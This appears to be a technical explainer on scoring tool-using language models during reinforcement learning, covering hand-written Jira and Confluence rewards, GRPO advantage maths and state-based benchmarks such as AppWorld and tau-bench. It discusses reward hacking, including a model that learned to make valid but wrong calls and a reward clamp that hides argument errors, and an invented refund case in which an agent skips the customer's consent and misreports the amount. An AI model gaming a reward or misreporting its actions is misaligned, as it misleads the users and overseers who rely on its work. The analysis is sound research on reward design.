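# Can hand-written verifiable rewards scale to large APIs? Hand-written checkers, learned judges and generated checkers compared

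## What a verifiable reward is and what has to be checked in an API call

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. Developers now use this method to train models that operate other software, for example to open a ticket or change a booking. These models use an application programming interface (API), the set of operations that a service offers to other programs. Each operation is an endpoint, and the endpoints, their arguments and the rules for combining them make up the API surface. The model sends a tool call, which is a request to one endpoint with the argument values filled in, receives a response, and continues until it ends its turn. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the recorded messages, calls and responses are its trace.

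A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes from a model's attempt at a task. The program is called a checker or, in many papers, a verifier. In mathematics, a checker can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run tests. API calls have no such uniform check, so somebody has to decide which calls and values count as success. People can do that by hand for a few endpoints, but large services have hundreds, and it is an open question whether the method scales to that many.

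### One request and seven ways to fail it

Take a short request to Jira, the work-tracking product of the software company Atlassian: create a sub-task under ABC-123 and assign it to a named user. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on requests of this kind in a synthetic copy of Jira. A good rollout there first reads ABC-123 to confirm that it exists, and then sends one call of this shape:

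```
create_issue(fields = {
  "project":   {"key": "ABC"},
  "parent":    {"key": "ABC-123"},
  "summary":   "Write QA test cases",
  "issuetype": {"id": "10003"},
  "assignee":  {"accountId": "admin123"}
})
```

The code 10003 marks the new issue as a sub-task. Much of this structure appears in the schema, the machine-readable description of an endpoint's arguments: their names, types, required fields, allowed values and defaults. A program can compare any call with the schema without knowing what the user wanted, but this catches only some mistakes.

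| What goes wrong | In this request | Can the schema alone detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong endpoint | The model adds a comment to ABC-123, or calls an invented `create_subtask` | Only the invented name |
| Missing field | The call has no `summary`, or no `assignee` | Only for fields that the schema lists as required |
| Wrong nested key | `parent` holds the bare text "ABC-123" instead of an object with a `key` | Yes |
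| Valid but wrong value | The parent is ABC-132, or the assignee is a different colleague | No |
| Wrong order | The model creates the sub-task before it has looked up the user's account | No |
| Duplicate write | The model creates the same sub-task twice | No |
| Stopping early | The model reads ABC-123 and ends its turn | No |

These failures are common. In one trace printed by Vissa and colleagues, the untrained model read the existing records and then stopped. In another, it put the parent in the wrong shape and kept sending create calls in other wrong shapes. *ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of tool-use errors, has separate categories for wrong argument values, invented argument names, wrong types, invented functions and repeated calls. In an example from *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025), the model invented the name `show_assigned_departments` where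 the endpoint had `cansee_assigned_department`. Most models in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) consistently produced wrong values and type errors. Even watt-tool-70B, a model specialised in tool use, got only 91.2% of its calls fully right.

Constrained decoding can already prevent most of the errors that a schema check detects, without any training. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how it works. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, and after every token (the small unit of text that a model produces) the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. On OpenAI's benchmark of complex schemas, training alone had brought the model to 93%, and adding the constraint brought it to 100%. *Strict tool use* promises that Anthropic's models will always name a real tool and supply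 arguments that match the schema, so that a field for the number of passengers contains 2 and never "two". Neither company promises that the values will be correct, and OpenAI warns that a valid object may still contain mistaken ones. A reward that tests only schema conformance therefore teaches the model little that a decoder could not have enforced.

A call can match the schema and still break the service's own rules or refer to data that doesn't exist. Atlassian's documentation for the server edition of Jira requires a parent for a sub-task but not for an ordinary issue, so a flat list of required fields for the create endpoint won't catch a sub-task with no parent. The parent key ABC-999 is well formed even if no such issue exists. A working copy of the service would reject both calls, and the error message would appear in the trace. But it would accept a sub-task under ABC-132 with the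 wrong colleague's name on it. To catch that mistake, the checker needs a reference that gives the expected calls, argument values or final state for this particular request.

The title is hard to check for a different reason. The request above does not give one, so any sensible title is correct. Requiring the exact title "Write QA test cases" would reject other good titles, but ignoring the field would let nonsense through. A more careful schema cannot solve this, which is one reason some developers let a model do part of the scoring.

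### Who scores, and what they score

A training reward can come from a checker, a learned reward model or a judge. A checker is a program with fixed rules. A learned reward model is a model trained on labelled examples to score attempts. A judge is a general language model prompted to score an attempt, usually with written criteria. These categories can overlap. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a learned reward model scored attempts at mathematics problems, but its training labels came from a rule that compared answers.

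The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each substitute for fixed rules. Trained reward models clearly outperform simple prompting, but they are expensive to train and generalise poorly. Judges need no training, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. A checker has none of these biases and gives the same verdict every time on the same input. It can still be consistently wrong, because "verifiable" means only that a program can compute the score.

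Hand-written checkers, learned judges and generated checkers can each work from the trace, meaning the record of the model's calls, or from the state, meaning the contents of the service's database or files after the attempt. For the Jira request, a trace check looks for a create call with the right arguments. A state check looks for one new sub-task under ABC-123 with the right assignee, whatever calls produced it. Trace checks are easier to run because they don't need a live service, and Vissa and colleagues computed their Atlassian rewards from the trace alone. The trace also records events that leave no mark on the final state, such as a rejected call or a duplicate that the model created and then deleted.

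Checking the trace is hard because many different traces are correct. The model may create the sub-task with its assignee in one call, or create it first and assign it in a second. It may identify the parent by key or by numeric id, since Atlassian's documentation permits both. Huang and colleagues criticize evaluation against a single reference path more generally, because it gives no credit to other correct solutions. A state check accepts any sequence of calls that produces the right final state. However, it needs a working service that can be reset before every rollout, and it can't verify a task that only looks something up, because the state doesn't change. It must also cover the rest of the database, or a model that creates the right sub-task and deletes three others will pass.

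### What grows when the API grows

How much an author has to write by hand depends on how the reward checks calls. Suppose a service has 300 endpoints with six arguments each. Writing one program per endpoint takes 300 programs, and writing one rule per argument takes 1,800 rules. A list of acceptable call sequences grows faster than either, because calls that don't depend on each other can come in any order. Four such calls allow 24 orders, and six allow 720. If the author instead writes one general comparison of final states and supplies a reference for each task, the number of references depends only on the number of tasks, so 2,000 training tasks need 2,000 references whether they use ten endpoints or all 300.

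This last design moves some of the work elsewhere, since a state check needs 300 working endpoints, and a developer who cannot train against the live service has to build them. Vissa and colleagues concede that their own hand-written rewards do not scale, but that is a claim about one particular design. For every other design, we have to ask again what the human effort scales with and whether a general rule or a model can supply that part.

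### Two kinds of error and two ways to measure agreement

A checker, reward model or judge makes a false acceptance when it scores a wrong attempt as correct, and a false rejection when it scores a correct attempt as wrong. For example, a checker that doesn't check the assignee produces false acceptances. One that compares the parent field with the text "ABC-123" produces a false rejection whenever the model gives the numeric id instead. Making a checker stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

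A checker's false accept rate is the share of wrong rollouts it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of correct rollouts it rejects. Suppose that 20 of 100 rollouts are correct, and that a checker falsely accepts 5% of the wrong ones and falsely rejects 10% of the correct ones. It then accepts 4 wrong rollouts and 18 correct ones, so 4 of the 22 rollouts it rewards, or 18%, are failures. At the same error rates, that share is larger on harder tasks because fewer rollouts are correct. If the model can reliably produce a failure that the checker accepts, training may lead it to do so. This is reward hacking, in which the model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task.

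Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to compare one scorer with another, or with people. It measures agreement beyond chance as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of attempts on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance level. For example, two raters who each accept 90% of attempts and agree on 82% of them have a kappa of 0, because they would agree on 82% by chance.

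AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits a scorer that returns a number instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Even with a perfect ranking, the score threshold for accepting an attempt still has to be chosen.

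### From scores to training

Most of the training runs at issue here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops it. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each with the others. The advantage of rollout *i* is

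A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes the calls and text of that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The formula also includes a clip and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which keep each step small. When the reward comes only at the end, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage.

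Suppose the model attempts the Jira request four times. Rollouts A and B succeed, and B identifies the parent by its numeric id. C picks the wrong assignee, and D stops after the first read. The true rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the checker rejects B because the id does not match the text in its reference, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

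| Rollout | True outcome | Advantage with true rewards | Advantage after the false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| B | Correct, parent given by id | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | Wrong assignee | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | Stopped early | −1 | −0.58 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, gives −0.5 for B instead of −0.58 and leaves the signs unchanged. The one wrong verdict has changed all four numbers. The update now pushes the model away from everything in B, including its correct read and correct assignee, as strongly as from the two real failures. It also penalizes those failures too little and reinforces A's way of writing the call too much. If the checker instead accepts a wrong rollout,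 making the rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, that rollout moves from −1 to +0.58.

A single checker error does more damage on a hard task. If only A had succeeded and the checker rejected it, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0, 0. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The same holds for 1, 1, 1, 1. If all four had failed and the checker accepted one of them, that failure would get an advantage of +1.73 and be the only behaviour reinforced. The effect of such errors over a whole run depends on how often they occur and whether they follow a pattern.

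Bay and Yearick derive the size of the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If *k* of *G* rollouts are correct, the update is the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k)) / G. The update is largest for an even split and zero when all the rollouts get the same reward. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* rewards are the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For four rollouts, this is 12.5% when the model succeeds half the time and 81% when it succeeds one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

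A lenient checker also creates silent groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group contributes less when most of its rollouts get the same score, even if many of them were wrong. Partial credit can break the ties, but dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges whatever difference remains. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. In an otherwise tied group, a bonus of 0.01 for reading the new sub-task back after creating it can therefore carry as much weight as the difference between success and failure.

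## Five Jira and Confluence workflows with hand-written rewards

Vissa and colleagues at the AI data company Centific wrote a separate reward for each workflow they trained on. Their July 2026 study tested whether reinforcement learning could teach small models to use one company's API without connecting to a live service or having a judge or a person score attempts during training. They built synthetic copies of parts of Jira and of Confluence, Atlassian's wiki product, and used them to train two of Alibaba's open Qwen models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-4B.

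Each copy fits in a few hundred lines of Python. It accepts calls in the same format as the real service and stores a small set of issues or pages that the calls can change. Identical calls always produce identical responses, and the software restores the original data before it scores a rollout. The reward depends only on the trace, so it takes less than a second to compute.

| Scenario | Typical request | Data in the copy | What the reward looks for |
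|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket transition | Resolve ticket ISK1 | 6 issues with 3 transitions each | Transition id, order of calls |
| Sub-task creation | Create a named sub-task under ABC-123 for admin123 | 2 parent issues, 3 users | Summary, parent, project, assignee, issue type |
| Page creation | Create a named page under page 789 in space PAY | 3 root pages in 3 spaces | Title, parent, space, body |
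| Page labelling | Label page 10001 correctly | 6 pages on technical, HR and operations topics | Expected labels, order of calls |
| Cross-product | Create one sub-task and one page | Jira and Confluence data together | Both sets of arguments, both writes |

Each scenario has 6 to 12 prompts, or 30 to 60 in all, and the researchers wrote the expected argument values for each prompt by hand. The creation prompts quote the title of the new issue or page, so the checker can compare it with a fixed text. The page body is one of four scored arguments, but the prompts don't specify what it should contain, and Vissa and colleagues don't state the rule for matching it. For labelling, a person had to decide in advance which labels each page should have.

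### How the cross-product reward adds up

The cross-product reward is the most complex of the five and the only one with a full list of published values. Most of its points come from argument values that match the expected ones. Structural bonuses encourage the model to read a resource, write to it, and then read the result back to confirm the change. Penalties apply to behaviour that would be costly or destructive on a real service.

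| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Five Jira arguments | 0.10 each, 0.50 in total |
| Four Confluence arguments | 0.10 each, 0.40 in total |
| Jira structure: read, write, confirm | 0.15 |
| Confluence structure: read, write, confirm | 0.15 |
| Bonus for completing both products | 0.15 |
| Missing create call | −0.25 for each product |
| Invalid Jira or Confluence payload | −0.25 each |
| Duplicate create call | −0.15 each |
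| Invented tool name | −0.15 each |
| Calls beyond six | −0.05 each |

The positive terms sum to 1.35. The code subtracts the penalties and then clamps the result to between 0 and 1. The model can earn the bonuses only if its calls leave each product in a "valid state", a condition meant to stop it from earning them without a usable write.

For example, a request might be for a sub-task called "Write Release Notes" under ABC-123, assigned to admin123, and a page called "Release Notes 1.0" under page 789 in space PAY. In an invented attempt, a model assigns the sub-task to the wrong colleague and then creates the same sub-task again. The score depends on whether a wrong assignee violates the valid-state condition, so the table covers both cases.

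| Step in the invented trace | What counts | Condition ignores the wrong assignee | Condition fails on the wrong assignee |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_issue` for ABC-123 | Read before write | +0.05 | 0 |
| `get_page` for 789 | Read before write | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| `create_issue`, wrong assignee | Four of five values, write step | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| `create_page`, all correct | Four of four values, write step | +0.45 | +0.45 |
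| Both products complete | Completion bonus | +0.15 | 0 |
| `create_issue` again, same values | Duplicate | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.75** |

If the condition ignores the assignee, this attempt gets full marks. The user ends up with two sub-tasks, both on the wrong person's list.

### How much error the clamp could hide

The clamp can hide argument errors because the positive terms add up to 1.35 and the maximum score is 1.0. A rollout that reads, writes and confirms in both products could get three of its nine arguments wrong, lose 0.30, and still get the maximum score, since it has 1.05 before clamping. A rollout that skips the confirming reads starts from 1.25 and could get two arguments wrong and still get the maximum.

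This is an inference from the published values, and it holds only if a wrong value triggers no other loss. If one wrong value instead cancels the structural bonus for that product and the completion bonus, the best possible total falls from 1.35 to 0.95, and the error is visible. If the payload penalty also applies, the total falls to 0.70. However, Vissa and colleagues describe that penalty as being for an invalid shape, and the wrong colleague's account id has a valid shape. Their copy of `create_issue` validates the parent and the project but, by their description, not the assignee. Errors in the assignee and the title are therefore the most likely to go undetected.

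Once the model had earned the other reward terms, the clamp left it no incentive to confirm its writes, the last step of the pattern that the bonuses were supposed to teach. The effect shows in a published trace, in which the trained model read both parent resources, made both writes correctly and stopped without reading either result back. By the published values, this earns 1.25, which the clamp reduces to 1.00. Confirming the writes would have raised the total to 1.35, but the reward would still have been 1.00. Dividing the total by 1.35 instead of clamping it at 1 would have kept the incentive.

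Multiplying terms is another way to keep a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) multiplies scores for four dimensions of correctness, beginning with the format of the call. If any score is zero, the product is zero. The drawback is a weaker signal early in training, when most attempts fail on something and a sum would still give them partial credit.

The published values also can't produce one of the published scores. In a trace from early in training, the model put the parent in the wrong shape, kept retrying, and received a reward of 0.52. Every value in the reward table is a multiple of 0.05, so no combination of them gives 0.52. The score is also too high. The printed trace has four extra create calls, although the accompanying text counts five. Even with four, and with every positive term except the parent's, the penalties for duplicates,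 excess calls and one invalid payload would leave at most 0.30. The score may come from an earlier version of the reward or from a term missing from the table. Vissa and colleagues believe the published description is enough to rebuild the reward exactly, but it isn't.

### What training achieved

Vissa and colleagues trained the smaller model on ticket transitions and the larger one on the other four scenarios, using GRPO with 4 to 16 rollouts per prompt. A run stopped when the average reward had changed by less than 0.01 for 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the prompts). The smaller model needed one graphics card and the larger model needed two. For comparison, they gave the untrained models the same requests and scored the outputs with the same checkers.

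| Scenario | Prompted Qwen3.5-4B | Trained Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Page creation | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Page labelling | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Sub-task creation | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Cross-product | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The gains are large, and three of the four scenarios reached 0.95 from scratch in fewer than 100 batches. The exception is page creation, which had the largest gain. Its published training curve starts from a model that had already learned the task and stays near 1.0 for 16 batches, so it shows stability rather than learning. On the cross-product scenario, the untrained model already had perfect scores on 8 of 12 rollouts. If the average of 0.92 covers those 12 rollouts, the other four averaged about 0.76, and only those four could improve with training.

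All these scores come from the training prompts because the study has no held-out set. Vissa and colleagues acknowledge that their results show a fit to those prompts and do not measure how the model handles new ones. The prompts leave considerable room for memorization. The sub-task scenario, for example, has two parent issues and three users, so there are only six combinations of parent and assignee. A model that had memorized all six would get the same score as one that had learned to identify the parent and assignee from the request.

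The study also uses the same reward to train the model and to measure the result, so any flaw in the reward affects both. A score of 1.00 on the cross-product scenario therefore cannot rule out the argument errors that the clamp may hide. In sub-task creation, the five field values contribute at most 0.50, so at least half of a perfect score comes from making the right calls in the right order. Vissa and colleagues argue that the improvement is real because, in the traces, the trained model reads before it writes, nests the arguments correctly, and stops without duplicates. The trace they print supports this, but it covers only one prompt, and they list audits for reward hacking as unfinished work.

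The main term of the labelling reward gives 0.10 for every expected label that the model adds. This measures recall, the share of the right labels found, which a model can improve by adding more labels of every kind. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a study of tool-use training in live environments, describes the same problem in a reward that counts how many expected calls a model made, where extra calls raise the chance of a match without penalty. A limit on the number of calls may restrain this in the Atlassian reward, but the published description mentions no deduction for a wrong label.

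The synthetic services never impose rate limits, refuse permission or return partial responses, as real services can. Vissa and colleagues propose to replay recorded responses, inject such faults, and run a few checks against a real test account. They didn't compare reinforcement learning with simpler options, such as fine-tuning the model on successful traces. The study therefore shows that their rewards can train a small model, but not that a company needs reinforcement learning to get the same result.

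### Two faults in the simplest reward

The ticket-transition reward gave 0.25 for each tool call, up to a maximum of 1.0, and did not penalize excess or invented calls, so four calls were enough for a full score. The untrained Qwen3.5-4B already averaged 1.00. In one rollout it called `transition_issue` nine times and still received the maximum. GRPO can learn almost nothing from a reward when most attempts get the maximum score.

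The second fault was a type error in the checker. Jira's schema defines the transition id as text, but the checker compared the model's value with an integer. Qwen3-1.7B followed the schema and therefore missed a bonus that Qwen3.5-4B received. This false rejection was systematic, so averaging over more rollouts would not have removed the error. Vissa and colleagues kept both faults in the published reward because their rollouts had used it, and they excluded the scenario from their main claims.

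The faults are still evidence about the method, even though the exclusion is fair. The researchers wrote five rewards for a handful of endpoints, and one was useless for training. They could find the problem from a few scores and traces. Several hundred rewards would require a routine way to search for such faults, which the study doesn't offer.

### What the claim about scale rests on

In their abstract, Vissa and colleagues state that writing rewards by hand does not scale beyond the few endpoints in the study. They are more cautious in their discussion of limitations, where they treat scaling to hundreds of endpoints as the main open question because they had tuned every reward through pilot training runs. Each pilot run exposed one of three problems. In some, the signal was too weak for the model to improve, and in others the model exploited a flaw in the reward. In the rest, all the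 rollouts in a group settled on the same partial solution, so their advantages fell to zero and learning stopped.

This experience makes the claim plausible, but it is a judgment based on five scenarios, not a measurement. The study doesn't report the hours spent on each reward, the number of pilot runs, or whether the fifth reward took less work than the first. That last point would matter a great deal for a service with 300 endpoints. If an author can reuse most of one create reward for the next, the work per endpoint should fall.

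Reuse appears to have been limited in the study. The cross-product scenario has the same four endpoints as the two creation scenarios, yet it has its own reward. The penalty for a missing create call is 0.25 there and 0.30 in the sub-task reward. If each new combination of endpoints needs fresh tuning, the work grows with the number of workflows, and 300 endpoints form 44,850 pairs. Even 300 workflows, with three pilot runs each, would require 900 pilot runs before the main training run.

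The study doesn't show that separate tuning was necessary. Vissa and colleagues did not test one fixed set of values across all scenarios, or a plain reward of 1 for a fully correct attempt and 0 otherwise. Several of their problems, including the clamp and the saturated ticket reward, come from the way they added up partial credit. A simpler reward would have avoided those problems, but the model might have learned more slowly, or not at all on the harder scenarios. The result is therefore stronger evidence against hand-tuning partial credit for each workflow than against hand-written checks in general.

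### What the schema of "create issue" can supply

As a remedy, Vissa and colleagues propose generating much of the reward from OpenAPI, a standard format for publishing the schemas of a service's endpoints. The argument terms would come from the list of required fields, and the type penalties from the declared types and allowed values. People would then tune only the structural bonuses and use pilot runs or a language model to check the generated reward.

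The create call for the sub-task "Write QA test cases" under ABC-123 shows how far this goes.

| Check | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| `create_issue` is a real endpoint | Schema |
| `summary` is present | Schema, if it marks the field as required |
| `parent` is an object that contains a `key` | Schema, if it describes the nested fields |
| A sub-task has a parent | Jira's rule connecting the two fields |
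| ABC-123 exists | Jira's data |
| The parent is ABC-123 and the assignee is admin123 | The task |
| The summary is "Write QA test cases" | The task |
| The model creates exactly one sub-task | The task |
| The model reads ABC-123 before it writes | The reward author's preference |

The expected values have to come from the task because the schema is the same whether the user wants the sub-task under ABC-123 or ABC-132. The expected number of writes also has to come from the task, because a second create call is a duplicate unless the user asked for two sub-tasks.

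The task also has to determine which arguments to score, because the list of required fields isn't a reliable guide. An ordinary Jira issue doesn't need a parent or an assignee, so a reward built from required fields would omit two of the five arguments that the sub-task reward scores. Scoring every optional field would penalize the model for leaving out fields that nobody asked for.

The schema can generate the penalties for invented names and malformed payloads, and it would have prevented the type error in the ticket checker. But constrained decoding already prevents many of the same mistakes without training, and the terms that make up most of the reward still need an expected value for each task. In the cross-product reward, 0.90 of the 1.35 available points depend on these values.

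A program could choose those values instead of a person writing them one by one. It would pick a parent issue, a user and a title from the synthetic data and put them into a request, so the correct answer would be set before the request was written. This would work for the sub-task and page requests, which include their values explicitly. It would not work for the request to label page 10001 correctly, because somebody has to read the page and decide which label fits.

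### Evidence from rewards and filters built on schemas

Several studies from 2026 used schema checks in a related way, but none repeated the Atlassian experiment with generated rewards. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a program can derive the structural checks. It generates fine-tuning and evaluation examples from an OpenAPI description without calling the service. In a pilot on 17 real and synthetic APIs, its checks caught 43 of 44 planted structural errors, while none were caught without the checks. The checks worked almost as well on five API descriptions that the researchers wrote and never published, so a model could not have seen them in training.

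That result supports the mechanical half of the proposal, with some qualifications. The checks reached 43 of 44 only after adversarial testing led to repairs to the verifier, the test code and the program that reads the schemas. Generated checks therefore needed debugging too, though a repair to a shared program benefits every endpoint, rather than only tickets as with the ticket reward. The planted errors were also structural by design, so the figure doesn't show how many wrong parents or assignees would get through. *EnterpriseSynth* used its checks to filter data, so no model trained against them and had the chance to learn to exploit gaps.

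*Synthesize and Reward* trained a model against such checks. Part of its reward scores each call on three equally weighted criteria and averages the scores across calls: whether the tool exists, whether all required arguments are present with compatible types, and whether the call runs without an error. The invented Atlassian attempt, with the wrong colleague and a duplicate sub-task, could score 100% on this part because a working Jira would accept all five calls.

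In that study's pilot runs, the validity score reached its ceiling well before the model reliably chose the right tools, and after that it could no longer guide the choice. The researchers added a bonus for calling tools named in the task's reference and a term for covering the expected steps. They also penalized excess calls, but only beyond a limit that a formula sets above the number of calls in the reference, because complex tasks can need extra calls to gather information. A task with four expected calls allows six before any penalty. The cross-product reward also allows six, but Vissa and colleagues set that number by hand. The formula replaces this hand-tuned value, although it still needs a reference for the task.

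*RODS* (2026) trains agents on conversations with several rounds of tool use, and checks schemas only in the first of three training stages. The reward in that stage distinguishes badly formatted output, calls that violate the schema, and valid calls that fail when executed. The later stages drop these distinctions and reward the share of turns that the agent resolves successfully. This order is reasonable because a model that cannot yet produce a valid call will rarely complete a task. General rewards can contain mistakes too. As printed, the first-stage formula gives zero to a rollout in which every call succeeds, because it counts only schema errors and failed executions as attempts. This is probably a mistake in the notation and not in the code.

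*TIER* (2026) shows most clearly the risk of relying on schema checks. It trains models to combine several tools without comparing their calls to a reference trace. Its reward checks the format, the schema, the execution and the final answer. An invented tool name reduces the schema score to zero, and a single failed call reduces the execution score to zero. When the researchers gave the final answer too little weight, the model learned to write valid calls that ran without errors but produced wrong answers, and training stalled. They had to weight the answer much more heavily than the other parts. This fix would not be available for a reward made only of schema and execution checks, because it doesn't score the answer.

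Free text raises the same difficulty, and exact matching can't solve it there. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), a model fills in structured reports, and one reward compares the field names in its output with the expected set. An exact match earns the full bonus. Otherwise the credit depends on the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either. If the output has four of the five expected names and one invented name, that ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. The researchers found that such rewards cannot distinguish text grounded in the prompt from generic filler in the right fields. They added a judge to make this distinction and told it to ignore the formatting, which the program had already checked.

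For a request that changes data, the state of the service after the attempt corresponds to the final answer in *TIER*. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on enterprise APIs, scores that state directly by comparing what changed with what should have changed. For the invented Atlassian attempt, the comparison would show two new sub-tasks where the user asked for one, both with the wrong assignee, no matter how many points the trace had collected.

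## Hand-written checks on the final state: AppWorld and τ-bench

Two benchmarks from 2024, AppWorld and τ-bench, already scored agents by the final state of a database. They were built to compare finished models, but their checkers return a pass or a fail for each attempt, which is enough for a training reward. AppWorld is more direct evidence on large APIs because its hand-written checks cover tasks on a service with hundreds of endpoints.

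### AppWorld's tests for intended and unintended changes

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. An agent operates them by writing programs that call their endpoints. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 457 endpoints, which AppWorld calls APIs, and 750 tasks. According to *ProST* (2025), the tasks come from 250 scenarios and need an average of 1.8 apps, 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code.

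After each attempt, a program checks the final database against several hand-written conditions, called assertions. The attempt passes only if all of them hold. Some assertions check for the intended result and others for unintended changes. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a flatmate $30 for a shared dinner. The assertions could require exactly one new payment of $30 to that flatmate and no change to any other record. An agent that pays twice would fail, and so would one that pays correctly but deletes an email.

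The author doesn't have to predict either mistake, because a test that lists the permitted changes rejects all others. The list must also include harmless changes, such as marking the email with the restaurant bill as read, or the test will reject correct attempts.

### How τ-bench computes the expected state

The software company Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024. In each task, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, following a written policy and talking to a customer played by another language model. The task author writes reference actions, the calls that a correct agent would make, instead of assertions. The checker compares the database that results from these actions with the one the agent leaves behind.

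*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also call tools, for example to switch off a phone's airplane mode. It lists five evaluation criteria, and each task uses some of them. The database and communication checks come from the original τ-bench.

| Criterion | What the checker looks at |
|---|---|
| Database check | Whether the final database matches the one produced by the reference actions |
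| Status assertion | Whether a named condition holds at the end, such as the phone having service |
| Communication check | Whether the agent's messages contain required information |
| Action matching | Whether every reference call appears somewhere in the trace |
| Natural-language assertion | Whether a statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" |

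The last criterion needs a judge. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that this criterion doesn't count towards the score in any airline or banking task in the current version, so programs alone determine those scores.

### Where the authors' work goes

τ-bench's retail agent has seven endpoints that write data and six that only read it. The same database comparison covers all seven write endpoints, so an eighth would need no new scoring code. Each of the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks still needs its own reference. AppWorld shows that people can write checks on the final state for a service with 457 endpoints, but it sets aside only 105 of its 750 tasks for training, which is few for reinforcement learning.

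In the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues reduced the work per task by combining smaller problems. Each problem has code that creates a fault, code that fixes it and an assertion about the final state. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, another turns it off, and the assertion checks that the phone has service. The problems fall into 15 groups, and a task takes at most one from each. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114. The software also confirms that each task's assertions hold after all the fixes and that the task isn't solved before then.

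This method suits faults that can occur together and have separate fixes. It is harder to apply to an airline's refund rules, where cabin class, insurance and membership all affect the answer. The telecom agent also has only 13 endpoints of its own, so the result shows how to create more tasks but not how to cover a large API.

Building the service still takes work for each endpoint. AppWorld includes 1,780 unit tests for the simulated apps themselves, almost four per endpoint, in addition to the checks for the tasks. For τ²-bench, language models drafted the tools, the data and the unit tests, and people corrected the code until the tests passed. *When Interfaces Speak* had a second annotator check every tool in its own benchmark against the domain's rules and the resulting database change, and kept a tool only if both annotators agreed it was correct.

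### A refund with the right database and the wrong conduct

A state check cannot detect behavior that has no effect on the state. In an invented retail example, a customer asks to return a $45 lamp and have the refund sent to the original card. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, describe the refund, wait for a yes before making it, and then report the result.

| Step | Correct attempt | Faulty attempt | Does the final database differ? |
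|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Asks for the email address and looks up the account | Accepts an order number from anyone | No |
| Check the order | Reads the order | Doesn't read it | No |
| Get consent | Describes the refund and waits for a yes | Skips this step | No |
| Make the refund | Returns the lamp, $45 to the original card | Makes the same call | No |
| Report the result | Says that $45 will go to the card | Says that $54 will go to a gift card | No |

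Both attempts pass the database check, and the other criteria detect only some of the differences between them. The communication check searches the agent's messages for fixed text, so it could require "45" and reject the false report, but it would also accept a message in which the agent promised $450. Action matching could require the agent to read the order, but it would accept a read that came after the refund. Neither criterion can establish that the customer agreed before the agent acted.

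A developer can make some of this conduct visible by having the service record it. In a banking task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent must call an endpoint that logs the identity check. When they removed that call from a successful attempt, the official checker rejected the result. Sierra describes another banking task in which skipping a step or doing it out of order leaves the database in the wrong final state. However, a log entry proves only that the agent made the logging call, not that it asked the customer anything.

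This limitation also affects how to read the scores. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SABER* that each additional wrong step that changes data cuts the odds of success on τ-bench by up to 92% in the airline domain and 96% in retail. Some of this effect comes from the scoring, since only such steps can alter the database. The figures don't show that skipped confirmations or false statements matter less to a customer.

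### What audits found in τ-bench

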